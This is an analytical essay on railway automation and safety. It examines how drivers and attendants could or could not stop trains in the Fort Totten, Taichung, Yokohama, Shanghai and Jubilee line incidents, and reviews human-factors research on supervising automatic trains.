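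Metrorail detected trains by sending an electrical signal along each section of track to a receiver at the far end. A train's wheels short-circuited the signal, and when it didn't reach the receiver, the system treated the section as occupied. Near Fort Totten, faulty electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver by another route, so the section appeared empty. The section had failed to detect nearly every train for the five days since a crew replaced one of its components. An undetected train received no speed command and began to brake, but if it was moving fast enough, it rolled into the next section, which detected it. The train that was hit had entered the faulty section slowly and stopped entirely inside it. The automatic train protection system then cleared the train behind it to run at 55 mph.

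The driver of the slow train was operating it manually. He distrusted the automatic station stops and had often refused to use ATO, citing the rule that gave drivers final responsibility for safety. The Board rejected this argument because the rule was meant for unusual dangers. The driver entered the section at about 25 mph when ATP allowed 45, which is why the train stopped where it did, although congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way. A right to overrule the system can therefore also do harm when someone uses it routinely, out of preference.

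The driver of the second train approached on a curve, with a fence blocking part of her view. In tests with similar trains, investigators found that she would have had a partial view of the stationary train from 1,180 feet and a full view from 470 feet. They calculated that if she had applied the emergency brakes as soon as she had a full view, she would still have hit it at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, she would have hit it at 44 mph. The brake button was down and there were skid marks on the rails, so she did brake, but her train had no data recorder to show when. The estimated impact speed of 49 mph suggests that she braked even later. The Board concluded that once the train was in full view, she did not have enough time to prevent the collision.

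A driver acting on the partial view could physically have stopped in time. At Metrorail's specified emergency rate of 3.2 mph per second, a train needs about 690 feet to stop from 55 mph. That left some 490 feet, or six seconds at that speed, for the driver to react and the brakes to take hold. But only a driver who already suspected ATP would have been likely to brake in time, because she would have had to conclude from a glimpse through a fence that the other train was stationary and that ATP had failed. About a minute earlier, the system had correctly stopped the driver behind the same train, and she had told her passengers that they were waiting for it to move.

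Prompt braking could still have saved lives, because an impact at 24 mph has about a quarter of the energy of one at 49 mph. The driver's role in guarding against this hazard was therefore weak, but not quite nominal.

The control centre had even less chance of preventing the collision. Its computers produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, which cleared without anyone having to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board found that controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision. Maintenance staff were best placed to prevent it. After two near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005, WMATA had devised a test that would have exposed the fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test.

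### Fifteen years of manual driving

After Fort Totten, WMATA turned ATO off across the system. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026) classes Metrorail as GoA1 from 2009 to 2025. Turning ATO off did not fix the fault, because ATO had followed a wrong speed command from ATP, and a driver in manual mode would have seen the same command on the display. The driver might have gone more slowly or braked sooner, but WMATA still had to find and repair the faulty circuits.

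Manual driving also has hazards. Metrorail's first fatal accident, in January 1982, began when a train in manual mode took the wrong route at a junction. A supervisor tried to pull it back without realising that it had derailed, and a car struck a concrete wall, killing three passengers. In 1986 a train ran through a red signal at Shady Grove. A manager told the 1996 investigators that no train had done this under automatic control before the accident they were investigating, so a person was presumably driving. The National Transportation Safety Board said that people, rather than the automatic system, had caused most of Metrorail's accidents up to then.

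WMATA restored ATO to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the last three lines on 15 June 2025. It said no automatic train had passed a red signal or had any other safety problem in those six months (Mass Transit, *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system*, 2025). But Metrorail had also gone nearly 20 years without such a failure in automatic mode before Shady Grove.

Drivers still make announcements, close the doors and watch the track. The doors now open automatically within three to five seconds of a stop, according to METRO Magazine's *WMATA Now Operating Auto Doors on All Rail Lines*. Drivers also take over in bad weather, near track work and when trains in both directions share one track, as WTOP News reported in *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time*. In November 1995, managers had abolished the drivers' duty to take over in bad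 weather.

### The dispute over station overruns

The return of ATO also brought back the overruns. The Red Line recorded about 220 between December 2024 and early April 2025, or around 60 a month, according to WTOP News' *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025). The whole system averaged about 35 a month in the mid-1990s, although the two counts may define an overrun differently.

Managers in the 1990s had treated overruns as an inconvenience to passengers. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the independent body that now oversees the system, took them more seriously. In April 2025 it advised WMATA to postpone ATO on the other lines. It approved ATO for the Green and Yellow Lines in May (WTOP News, *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines*, 2025), and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records its agreement for each remaining line.

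It was sensible to pause the rollout and find out why trains were not stopping where they should, even though WMATA reported no injuries or signal violations under ATO. An overrun by itself rarely hurts anyone, but at Shady Grove a one-car overrun had removed the train's lower speed limit, and a series of overruns had shown that the rails were too slippery for the braking that ATP assumed.

The pause also shows how much oversight had changed since 2009, when the body responsible for Metrorail's safety was a committee of six officials from Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia. It met once a quarter, had no office and could not make or enforce rules. The present commission can delay a change that WMATA wants, and it checks what staff do in practice. On 26 August 2025 one of its inspectors made an unannounced check of radio recordings and train movements from the previous day, when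 a failed track circuit had forced trains to share a single track. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) links the check to the conditions of the commission's approval that May. Unlike a rule book or a count of accidents, recordings of this kind can show whether controllers let drivers take over when the rules require it.

### Plans for a driverless Red Line

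On 23 April 2026, WMATA's board approved a capital programme that includes $913 million to modernise the Red Line and make it driverless. The target date is 2032, and every station would get platform doors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains* (2026). The vote allows WMATA to open talks with the federal government, which it hopes will provide funding, according to FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*. In October, McMurray wrote in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026) that the project was still years away and faced financial and technical hurdles. For now, Metrorail remains at GoA2, with a driver on every train.

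Workers object that the automatic system often fails and drivers have to step in. They also fear for their jobs. WMATA could settle the first point by logging the cause of every takeover and working out what would have happened if the train had stopped and waited. Many takeovers probably prevent delay rather than injury, but those on slippery rails may prevent injury.

Platform doors would deal with people getting onto the tracks, a hazard that drivers handle badly because they often have too little distance to stop. WTOP News' *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line* (2026) links the plan to repeated problems of this kind. But the doors would make overruns more disruptive and would do nothing about snow on the rails. About half of the Red Line's stations were above ground in 1996, and on that part of the line WMATA still has drivers take over in bad weather. Before it removes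 the drivers, WMATA will need either ATP limits based on how well trains can brake on slippery rails or a rule that slows or stops trains when snow starts.

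## Time and equipment to stop the train: staff on driverless lines

At Shady Grove, the driver had a brake button within reach and more than a minute to press it. On 10 May 2023, an attendant on a driverless train in Taichung, Taiwan, saw wreckage on the track about 12 seconds before her train hit it, and her brake button was under a locked cover. The collision killed one passenger and injured 15 others, including the attendant.

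Taichung's Green Line opened in 2021 as a GoA4 railway, with 18 stations and nearly all of its 16.7 km on a viaduct. In the early years the operator, Taichung Mass Rapid Transit Corporation, ran it as attended GoA4, with an attendant on every train. The company described the attendants as temporary customer-service staff who would answer questions and keep passengers from getting caught in the doors. Under its work manual, they also had to press the emergency brake as the situation required and report to the control centre if a person or object got onto the track.

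### From the falling boom to the collision

The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates public bodies, set out the sequence in its April 2024 investigation report (*調查報告*). The report drew on video, radio recordings, train data and interviews collected by the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board. Workers on top of a 31-storey building were using a smaller crane to dismantle a tower crane. The smaller crane dragged the tower crane's boom at an angle and buckled, and the boom fell beside the railway just as a train was stopping at Feng-le Park station.

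| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:27:03 | The train stops at the platform; part of the boom lands across the tracks ahead |
| 12:27:04 | The first ten power alarms appear in the control centre |
| 12:27:10 | The doors open, and the attendant steps out and faces the rear of the train |
| 12:27:13 | A security guard on the platform turns towards the noise |
| 12:27:19 | The attendant hears the departure chime and steps back in |
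| 12:27:21 | The guard reaches the end of the platform |
| 12:27:26 | The doors close |
| 12:27:29 | The train leaves |
| 12:27:31 | The guard raises a hand to signal to the attendant |
| 12:27:34 | The attendant calls the control centre and gets out her key |
| 12:27:40 | A controller answers and asks for her message |
| 12:27:46 | The train hits the boom at 43.7 km/h |
| 12:27:50 | The controller brings Feng-le Park up on the screen |

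The operator's own timings differ from some of these by a second or two.

The guard was the first to notice the danger. The building site was often noisy, but this bang was unusually loud. The guard saw dust, then a yellow steel frame across the track, and radioed the station manager before going to the end of the platform and shouting for the train to stay. The platform had no button for stopping a train. Other buttons cut the power to the rails to protect people who had to go onto the track, but some were beyond the door at the end of the platform and the rest were in locked boxes. Cutting the power would have held the train while it was standing, but once it was moving, it would have coasted.

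The attendant was looking the other way because the operator's procedure had her stand on the platform at each stop, with her back to the direction of travel, and watch passengers get on and off. When she saw the guard's raised hand from inside the moving train, she didn't know what it meant, because the operator had no standard hand signal for danger. She went to the front, saw smoke and then the boom, and called the control centre through her headset while taking out the key to the manual driving panel, which the operator kept locked so that passengers couldn't touch the controls.

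The radio procedure also delayed warnings, because attendants had to give their location and train number before their message. The transcript of her call breaks off partway through the word "immediately". The controller then asked her to go ahead, and the train hit the boom six seconds later.

The station manager could not make out the guard's radio message over the noise and went to look. The manager told investigators about calling the control centre to report smoke and getting no answer, but the recordings contain no such call. The train hit the boom as the manager gave the order to stop it.

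No machine detected the boom in time either. Taipei Times (2023) quoted a manager as saying that the line had a system for detecting objects and stopping trains. But the system relied on a bar at the front of each train, which applied the brakes only when the bar touched something. The line also had a 5 km/h limit where metal connected the two running rails, but the train was going too fast for this limit to have taken effect.

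### The control centre at lunchtime

The control centre normally had six people on duty. Three were at lunch, including the engineer who controlled trains on the main line, and colleagues were covering for them, which was a normal arrangement. The depot's controller was covering the main line but had the train-control screens set to the depot's test track and the area around the southern terminus.

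The boom had landed on the neighbouring track and cut its power, while the track in front of the train stayed live until the collision. After seven seconds, the system automatically restored power to the neighbouring track. The chief controller took this to mean the trains' supply was back to normal and turned to a separate failure in the supply to the stations. At 12:27:21, the depot's controller asked all stations to check for people trapped in lifts or hurt on escalators. Five seconds after the collision, another engineer phoned the power company.

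By the time the train came to rest, the power system had produced 302 alarms from all over the line. Most made no sound, and the strip at the top of the screen showed only the latest four. The Control Yuan criticised controllers for not finding out where the power had failed. It formally censured the operator, partly for not fixing long-standing faults in its displays, such as small text, missing warning sounds and vague descriptions.

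A main-line controller at the desk might have looked at Feng-le Park during the 26 seconds before the train left. Once the attendant had called, though, even a fully staffed control room would probably have been too slow. Control staff told investigators that they needed 10 to 20 seconds to find a train and about ten more to stop it. Had they started when the attendant's call began, they would have stopped the train 8 to 18 seconds after it hit the boom. The operator's head of operations told Taipei Times it would take about 20 seconds, which would also have been too long.

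### How close the attendant came

The train took 17 seconds to reach 43.7 km/h, or 12.1 metres per second. If it accelerated steadily, its acceleration *a* was 0.71 metres per second squared and it travelled about 103 metres. A train that starts to brake *T* seconds after leaving has already travelled *aT*²/2 metres and needs another (*aT*)²/(2*b*) metres to stop, where *b* is its braking rate.

If *b* is one metre per second squared and the brakes take two seconds to engage, *T* must be 13 seconds for the two distances to add up to 103 metres. The attendant had to press the button two seconds before that, within 11 seconds of departure, or by about 12:27:40. If the train accelerated faster at first and then held its speed, the deadline was one or two seconds earlier. This is only a rough estimate, because the braking figures are assumptions and Taipei Times put the boom farther away, about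 150 metres from the station.

The table compares the means of stopping the train. The time for the platform button is also an assumption.

| Means | Someone could begin at | Time needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform stop button, which the station did not have | 12:27:21 | 1 to 2 seconds | The train stays in the station |
| Attendant's brake, cover unlocked | 12:27:34 | Up to 3 seconds | The train stops at least 30 metres short |
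| Attendant's brake, cover locked | 12:27:34 | More than the 12 seconds she had | Collision |
| Remote stop from the control centre | 12:27:34 | 20 to 30 seconds | Collision |

The three-second figure comes from the operator, which trained its attendants after the collision to open an unlocked cover and press the button. Someone taken by surprise would probably be slower. The attendant would also have had to brake before making a radio call, whereas the operator's instructions at the time put the call first. Even so, the lock appears to have made an otherwise possible stop impossible. Braking too late to stop short of the boom would still have reduced the force of the impact.

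The operator already knew that attendants might need quick access to the brake. According to Taipei Times, the operator left the panels open when the wind reached force seven, in case something such as a signboard blew onto the track. But its president told city councillors that its risk assessments had not considered an object falling from above. Attendants therefore had a close to nominal role in dealing with obstacles, except in strong wind, when the open panels could give them a working one.

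Pressing a passenger emergency button before departure would have held the train in the station, but once the train was moving, it would have stopped only at the next station. The attendant got back on the train ten seconds before it left, so she had time to press a button, but she had not yet seen the boom.

### What the operator changed

Five days after the collision, the operator began running trains with the driving panels open. From 6 June it closed the covers again but left them unlocked. This allowed attendants to use the brake but also made it easier for passengers to interfere with the controls.

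The operator also adopted crossed arms above the head as a danger signal, and told platform staff to try to keep a train's doors from closing if they saw a hazard ahead. Attendants now had to check the track ahead at each stop as well as watch the passengers. That change might have helped most in this case, because an attendant who looked forward on stepping out at 12:27:10 would have had 19 seconds to keep the train in the station without touching the driving panel.

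Under another new rule, if either the rail that powers the trains or the stations' supply developed a fault, the control centre would hold every train at a platform and have staff check the tracks. If both failed together, as they did on 10 May, it would also cut the power along the whole line. Controllers no longer had to find the right train before acting, which had been the slowest part of a remote stop. However, a brief electrical fault can now halt the entire railway, so managers must be willing to accept many needless stops. Metrorail's rule after Shady Grove similarly based the response on a display reading instead of a judgement about danger.

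Some measures needed new equipment. FTV News reported that the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board, in an early bulletin, criticised the railway for having no way to detect large obstacles. The board's final report made 18 findings and six recommendations, according to FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024). The board urged the operator to put emergency stop buttons on platforms and the transport ministry to tighten the rules on construction beside railways. The operator had already proposed platform buttons and a longer-range detector.

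Taipei responded quickly to the same gap on its driverless Wenhu Line. In July 2023 it put two stop buttons on a platform at Nanjing Fuxing station, according to Pinzon's *Taipei Metro launches emergency stop buttons on Wenhu Line* (2023). The plan was to install buttons at 24 stations, with a fine of NT$50,000 for misuse, according to FTV News' *Taipei Metro to install emergency stop buttons on 24 stations* (2023). Passengers may also press the buttons, so a stop no longer depends on a member of staff being nearby, though this makes false alarms more likely.

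Work on the control centre's alarms took longer. The operator awarded a contract for the power alarms in May 2025, and work began that June, with 12 months allowed (Control Yuan, 2026). The Control Yuan (2026) noted in a separate follow-up that the construction rules changed in November 2024 and now require anyone planning to lift loads at height within the restricted zone beside a metro line to submit a safety assessment and a work plan. Preventing the boom from falling would also have protected people in the street, without requiring anyone on the railway to react within seconds.

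Taichung's faults in 2026 were more ordinary. On 4 June, a day after the whole line had stopped, a signalling fault delayed trains and held one outside a station. Staff drove trains manually at low speed until the system recovered about 40 minutes later, according to ETtoday's *中捷又發生營運異常！「連2天出事」捷運公司道歉* (2026). The Central News Agency's *中捷綠線月台門開關異常 4列車受影響* (2026) reported that in August a failed platform-door controller delayed four trains by an average of four minutes. In cases like these, staff who can work the equipment by hand mainly save time, although manual driving has its own risks, as the derailment at West India Quay showed.

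The city's annual inspection that month found two minor faults and made 35 suggestions. *中捷綠線年度定檢完成 旅客滿意度95.6%！中市持續精進安全與服務品質* (Liu, 2026) reports that the suggestions included considering AI recognition for the control centre and improving emergency response at stations with few staff. An obstacle detector would help with the first condition, noticing the hazard. To prevent a collision like the one in 2023, it would also have to stop the train or alert someone who could do so within a few seconds.

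### Yokohama and Shanghai

An attendant may have little time to stop the train even when the fault is in the train itself. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train with no staff aboard set off in the wrong direction from Shin-Sugita, the end of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, and hit the buffer about 25 metres behind it. More than a dozen passengers were hurt. A wire that carried the direction command had broken, and the motors stayed set to their previous direction.

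A train accelerating at one metre per second squared covers 25 metres in about seven seconds. If it brakes at the same rate, it must start to slow within five seconds to stop in that distance. With a two-second brake delay, an attendant would have had only three seconds to realise that the train was going the wrong way and press a button. An attendant with a hand on the control might have managed it, but one helping passengers in the middle of the train almost certainly would not have.

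The operator reopened the line three days later with drivers at the controls and restored automatic running at the end of August. Using drivers was a reasonable temporary measure because they could react to a wrong movement while engineers dealt with the fault. A permanent remedy had to stop the train automatically whenever it moved in a different direction from the one commanded. Equipment can check for this continuously and respond without the three seconds a person needs to accept that the train is going the wrong way.

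On 22 January 2022, a passenger leaving a train at Qi'an Road station on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 got caught at the platform doors. A station employee came to help, but the passenger died. The employee had plainly noticed the danger, but trying to pull someone free does not stop the train from leaving, and an employee who tries that first may have no time left to stop it. Staff at platform doors therefore need a control that prevents the train from starting, and training to use it before doing anything else. Taichung made a similar change to the emergency notices in its trains, which now tell passengers to press the emergency button before using the intercom.

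### GoA2.5 in Japan

Japanese railways have developed an arrangement in which a computer drives the train and an attendant without a train driver's licence sits at the front, mainly to stop it in an emergency. They call this GoA2.5, although the IEC scale has no such grade. JR Kyushu introduced it on the Kashii Line, near Fukuoka, in March 2024. The line has level crossings, so obstacles on the track are a more common hazard there than on Taichung's viaduct.

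GoA2.5 corrects several of the faults that left the Taichung attendant unable to stop the train. The attendant faces the track, has a stop control within reach and needs no permission from the control centre. An attendant working this way at Feng-le Park who saw the boom land would have had 26 seconds to act before departure and roughly ten more after it. All five conditions could have been met for that hazard.

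Staff have less time to act on a moving train. On the same braking assumptions, a train at 72 km/h needs 240 metres to stop. If a car drives onto a level crossing 100 metres ahead, neither a licensed driver nor an attendant can prevent the collision, although either can reduce its force. A railway should compare sighting distances with braking distances along the whole route, in darkness and rain as well as on a clear day. The results would show where an attendant can prevent a collision and where the crossing needs a detector that stops trains earlier.

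The lack of a licence matters less for stopping a train than for deciding when to stop it. An attendant can press a button when a car is on the line without knowing how to drive a train, but less obvious hazards require more knowledge. A GoA2.5 attendant could be as unsure as the new driver at Shady Grove unless training covers abnormal speeds, unfamiliar noises and the rare cases when stopping at once may be the wrong choice, such as a fire in a tunnel. After a stop, a train that can't continue automatically may also have to wait for a licensed driver.

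Attendants' permission to stop the train depends in practice on what happens after a mistaken stop. If managers treat every false alarm as a failure, attendants will learn to wait until they are certain, and by then the train may be too close to stop in time.

Under GoA2.5, the attendant therefore has the equipment to stop the train and, at least on paper, permission to use it, while time and knowledge depend on the line and the training. GoA2.5 does least to secure the first condition, because the attendant must keep watching the track even though it is nearly always clear and the train nearly always drives itself correctly.

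## Attention and skill in drivers who supervise automatic trains

Drivers on GoA2 lines, like the attendants on the Kashii Line, have to stay attentive for long periods. The best-known account of why people do this badly is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so the longer the machine works well, the worse they get at the work they are supposed to take over. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The European Union Agency for Railways, ERA (2022), still cites the paper when it says that people come to depend on automation and perform worse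 when it fails.

Drivers who supervise automatic trains face three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. A driver's attention can lapse during a long quiet spell, and the driver may then miss a hazard. Skill can fade over months or years without practice, and the driver may then not know what to do. Even an alert, well-trained driver can be overwhelmed when a fault turns a nearly idle job into a very busy one within seconds. The sudden workload can make it harder both to notice hazards and to work out what to do, and it leaves less time to act.

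### What the simulator studies measured

Most of the experiments on train drivers come from the German Aerospace Center, where Niels Brandenburger, Anja Naumann and others put professional drivers in a realistic main-line simulator. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations*, timed how quickly 26 drivers reacted to unexpected critical events. Drivers reacted more slowly when a computer controlled the speed than when they controlled it themselves. Experience made no significant difference, though with so few drivers the experiment could easily have missed one.

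Reacting to an event is only the first step in taking over, and research on cars gives some idea of how long the rest takes. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), gives 12 to 15 seconds as sufficient warning for most drivers after more than half an hour of automated driving. A train at 72 km/h covers 240 metres in 12 seconds, and then needs about the same distance again to stop. But a train driver doesn't have to steer, and can press a brake button without first understanding the whole situation. The road figure is probably a better guide to how long a driver needs to start dealing with a fault than to how long an emergency stop takes.

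The evidence linking automation to driver fatigue is weaker than people usually suggest. In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) tested 26 drivers for two hours in manual and automatic modes, using physiological measures and the drivers' own ratings. The drivers grew more tired over time, but the mode made no detectable difference.

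Two years later, *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) did find a difference between grades. In the study, 32 professional drivers were divided into groups working at different grades of automation and rated their sleepiness before and after a two-hour session. Those at an intermediate grade reported more fatigue than those at a high grade. The high-grade group worked as remote operators in a control centre, where they monitored automatic trains and drove one by remote control when the system requested it. This group also reported a higher workload.

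Bosch and Naumann (2025), in *The Human Factor in Grades of Automation Level 2*, sum up this research by saying that GoA2 brings more monotony, less work and a greater risk of fatigue. That may well be right, but the experiments are better evidence that monotony tires people than that ATO does. The experiment that directly compared driving by hand with supervising a computer found no difference in fatigue, and the one that found a difference compared supervision in a cab with a more varied job in a control centre. Brandenburger (2021), whose dissertation *Remote Control of Automation* draws the experiments together, also treats monotony as the reason intermediate grades do badly.

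The most detailed numbers are on workload. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues asked 29 drivers to rate their workload from 0 to 200, with 100 marked as ideal. On a rural stretch with an older protection system, where everyone drove by hand, the average was 96. On high-speed stretches with the European Train Control System, which shows drivers their speed limits in the cab, the average was 75 for those driving by hand and 66 for those supervising automatic train operation.

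So most of the drop came before the computer took over the driving. If the display in the cab caused it, switching ATO off would restore only a small part of the workload drivers had lost. But the two kinds of track also differed in speed and scenery, which could also have contributed to the drop. The further drop of nine points under ATO was not statistically significant. With only 14 drivers in one group and 15 in the other, its margin of error is about 20 points either way, so ATO may have had no effect or a large one. Brandenburger and colleagues add that ATO was new to the participants, and that curiosity may have kept them more alert than they would be after a year of using it.

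A newer and much longer report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research programme, concludes that moving from GoA1 to GoA2 exposes drivers to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*). That conclusion comes from a desk analysis comparing a driver's tasks at the two grades. The comparison starts from current work on Sweden's Iron Ore Line and relies partly on earlier literature for GoA2. The analysis is a careful prediction, but it doesn't independently confirm the German experiments.

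In the report's simulation, run in the Netherlands, drivers and controllers operated a railway between Hoofddorp and Weesp. The workload of the traffic and network controllers went up. Information from ATO didn't match the software and procedures they used to manage traffic. Better software might remove that problem, but until it does, drivers with too little to do may call overloaded controllers for help.

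Loss of skill is central to Bainbridge's argument, but of the three problems it has the least direct evidence on railways. A two-hour session is too short to show a skill fading over several years. The skills that matter also change with the job. *The Impact of Railway Automation on Train Driver Tasks and Skills* (Brandenburger and Naumann, 2018) presented a survey of job requirements with 21 participants, in which dependability and perseverance scored highest for a GoA2 driver, ahead of reaction time and precise control. A driver could keep their braking skill and still be poor at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

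### Fifty-six seconds with the doors open

On the morning of Saturday 1 September 2018, a Jubilee line train in London stopped normally at 16 stations in a row, and for 33 minutes its driver had only routine work to do. At the next stop, Finchley Road, some of the doors opened by themselves, others stayed shut, and none responded to his controls.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) traces the fault to broken ventilation fans and passenger displays. These had been sending streams of fault messages, which probably overloaded the train's computers and made some restart. In that state, the train let passengers open doors with doorway buttons that London Underground no longer used but had not yet disconnected. Onboard equipment had been recording the messages for two days, but nobody at London Underground routinely checked such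 records.

The driver saw on a monitor that a passenger was standing at a closed door, and he kept pressing the buttons. Twenty-four seconds after the train stopped, a tone warned him that it was due to leave in ten seconds. By the time he gave up, he had pressed the door buttons 52 times, including 27 presses to close the doors. He later said he had been so focused on the doors not opening that he didn't notice they weren't closing either.

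After 81 seconds the driver opened the cab door to look along the train. Two seconds later he turned the switch that bypasses the door interlock, the circuit that stops a train from moving off with a door open. He had meant to turn the switch that lets a driver open the doors when the normal controls fail. The bypass switch was higher on the panel, under its own flap, with a plastic seal that he had to break. He knew he had broken a seal but didn't realise what that meant.

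The driver told the passengers that he would deal with the problem at the next station, then pressed the start buttons. The train ran for 56 seconds to West Hampstead, reaching 62 km/h, with 10 of its 28 doorways open. About 30 people were aboard, and none fell out. Some took photographs, but nobody used an alarm until the train had stopped, perhaps because his announcement had led them to think he already knew.

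Several things should have alerted the driver that not every door was shut. A blue light on the console, which comes on only when they all are, was off, but the sun was shining into the cab and he was shading the monitors with his hands. A message that the interlock was bypassed appeared silently on a screen on the far side of the cab. London Underground's own specification had called for an audible warning if a driver tried to start in this condition, but the train had none, and the investigators couldn't establish why.

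RAIB says that fatigue, low blood sugar and a sudden increase in workload probably influenced the driver, together or separately. He said that he had "zoned out" and made "rushed decisions". He had slept for about six hours, though he often slept less before a shift, and had not eaten for about 13 hours. He also said that he had needed less sleep since ATO arrived, because the job took less concentration. Automation therefore probably contributed, but the case doesn't show how a rested driver who had eaten would have performed.

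The driver had practised dealing with door faults in January, so a simple lack of training is a poor explanation for his mistake. But the training took place in a depot, where drivers broke the seal and turned the bypass switch themselves but only talked about the switch he later needed. That switch works properly only when the train has stopped at a platform, which is hard to reproduce in a depot. RAIB thinks he may have come to associate the bypass switch with door faults in general. Bainbridge worried about people who get no practice, but this driver may have practised the wrong action and repeated it under pressure.

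The interlock had worked and would have held the train at the platform, but the train left because somebody aboard could override it. For this hazard, the protection failed through the driver, so any assessment of the role's value should count the incident as a harm the role caused.

### What two passed assessments missed

London Underground had no reason to worry about this driver. Assessors watched him work on 31 January and 5 July 2018 and both times found him competent, including at station stops and with the doors. A manager's review in February raised no concerns. He had received a commendation in November 2017 for helping an injured passenger and another in April 2018 for noticing clothing caught in closed doors, the kind of hazard a GoA2 driver is there to catch.

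The rules require a driver to wait for the blue light, check the whole edge of the platform again and only then start the train. The train's data recorder shows that at three of the 16 stations before Finchley Road, the driver pressed the start buttons at about the moment the light came on, and at five more he pressed them less than a second afterwards. He therefore could not have done the check as the rules describe it at half of the stations. About four seconds pass before the train moves, so he could still have looked at the monitors, but if he had seen a problem he would have had to stop a train after giving the command to start.

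If he had worked like this all year, with an even chance of a rushed start at each stop, an assessor who watched ten stops would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing no rushed starts. Either he took more care when someone was watching, or the assessors didn't notice gaps of less than a second, or the habit had grown since July. The first two seem more likely to me than a new habit formed in eight weeks, and either would make the assessments a poor measure of everyday work.

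On 31 January 2018, the day of his first assessment, a Central line train left Notting Hill Gate station with a passenger trapped in its doors, dragging and seriously injuring them. RAIB found that the driver of this train, like him, had been pressing the start buttons without leaving enough time to scan the monitors. It linked this to a light workload and to repeating the same few actions at every station. Some Jubilee line drivers also wrongly believed that ATO would never let a train leave with a door open, which would make the check seem like a formality.

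The two cases differ in a way that affects the remedy. At Notting Hill Gate nothing was wrong with the train, and the driver's attention had drifted from a routine task. At Finchley Road the driver was busy when he made his worst mistake. His case looks more like one at Warren Street on the Victoria line in July 2011, when a driver trying to avoid delay bypassed the interlock and left with every passenger door open. Afterwards London Underground changed its training to remind drivers to ask for advice, and in 2013 the rail regulator recorded the recommendation as implemented. The Finchley Road driver still didn't call the control centre. The controllers didn't call him either, because they normally waited until a delay passed two minutes.

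An ordinary assessment is a poor guide to how a driver behaves after a thousand stops with nobody watching, and it shows almost nothing about how they would handle an unfamiliar fault under time pressure. London Underground could check the unobserved stops from records its trains already make, by measuring the time between the blue light coming on and the driver pressing the start buttons. Drivers might learn to pause for two seconds without looking, so this measure would work best alongside deliberately planted errors. Testing how drivers respond to a sudden fault requires a simulator.

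### Weighing the remedies

London Underground already had two full simulators for Jubilee line trains, but in recent years it had used them only to familiarise trainees. The simulators can reproduce the door fault, which a depot can't. RAIB recommended that London Underground consider using them for fault-finding, along with quick reference guides for drivers whose workload suddenly rises. Simulator practice is the remedy that best fits what went wrong at Finchley Road, since drivers could practise calling the control centre despite the pressure of the departure tone. Its effect on real incidents has not yet been measured. A sensible trial would give drivers an unrehearsed fault some months after the training and count how many stop and call the control centre.

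*Scheduled manual driving* has the longest history. Metrorail had weekly practice until its managers abolished it in 1995. After Notting Hill Gate, RAIB suggested manual driving where feasible, and Brandenburger and Naumann propose mandatory periods of it to counter fatigue and maintain perceptual skills. It should preserve the ability to drive by hand in snow or after an ATO failure. It is much less certain to keep drivers alert, because those in the 2017 fatigue experiment were just as tired after driving manually. It also would not have prepared the Finchley Road driver for a door fault.

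Vigilance devices target drowsiness. The oldest is the dead man's handle, which a driver must operate to show that somebody is still in charge. After Notting Hill Gate, London Underground looked at newer equipment, including wearable sensors and a monitoring system already used on London's trams. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) tested several possible signals on 14 professional drivers. Each driver made three automatic runs in a simulator, with a tiring 55-minute memory task during the second. By the third run, drivers missed more of the handle's reminders, blinked for longer and felt sleepier, but of eight measures only heart rate variability changed by a statistically significant amount. That change is hard to interpret because heart rate variability fell, whereas the researchers had predicted that it would rise with fatigue.

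Even a reliable sensor would have limited use. It might wake a driver who is nodding off between stations, but one who presses buttons 52 times in under two minutes would pass almost any check of whether he is awake.

Another approach is to give drivers more to do. Brandenburger and Naumann suggest closer checks of the technical displays at stations and more regular communication with trackside staff, and RAIB suggested extra tasks to help drivers stay attentive. This fits the finding that remote operators with a higher workload were less tired. I am still wary of it. Checking the doors already guards against a real hazard, yet drivers were doing it without thinking because they did it at every stop. An added check that never finds anything is likely to become just as automatic. Added tasks can also make staff look away from a hazard, as the attendant in Taichung did while watching the passengers.

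Some of the most useful changes don't depend on the driver's attention. On the Central and Victoria lines, ATO will not start a train if the driver has bypassed the interlock while a door is open. RAIB thinks that this feature might have prevented the Finchley Road incident, because the driver would have needed the control centre's permission to continue manually and would have had to explain why. The Jubilee line's trains had neither this feature nor the audible warning that London Underground had added to Victoria line trains after the Warren Street incident. London Underground had not checked whether its other trains needed the warning. Such safeguards are easier to introduce than a redesigned job, but they work only for mistakes that engineers have anticipated.

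The remaining option is to remove the driver from the cab. Naumann and Brandenburger, in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, argue that the human problems of GoA2 and its limited gains in capacity may favour GoA3. In their design, when a driverless train reaches the limits of its automation, a remote operator diagnoses the fault or drives the train from a control room. Brandenburger makes the wider case in another ERA (2022) paper, arguing that people are better employed solving problems than watching for them.

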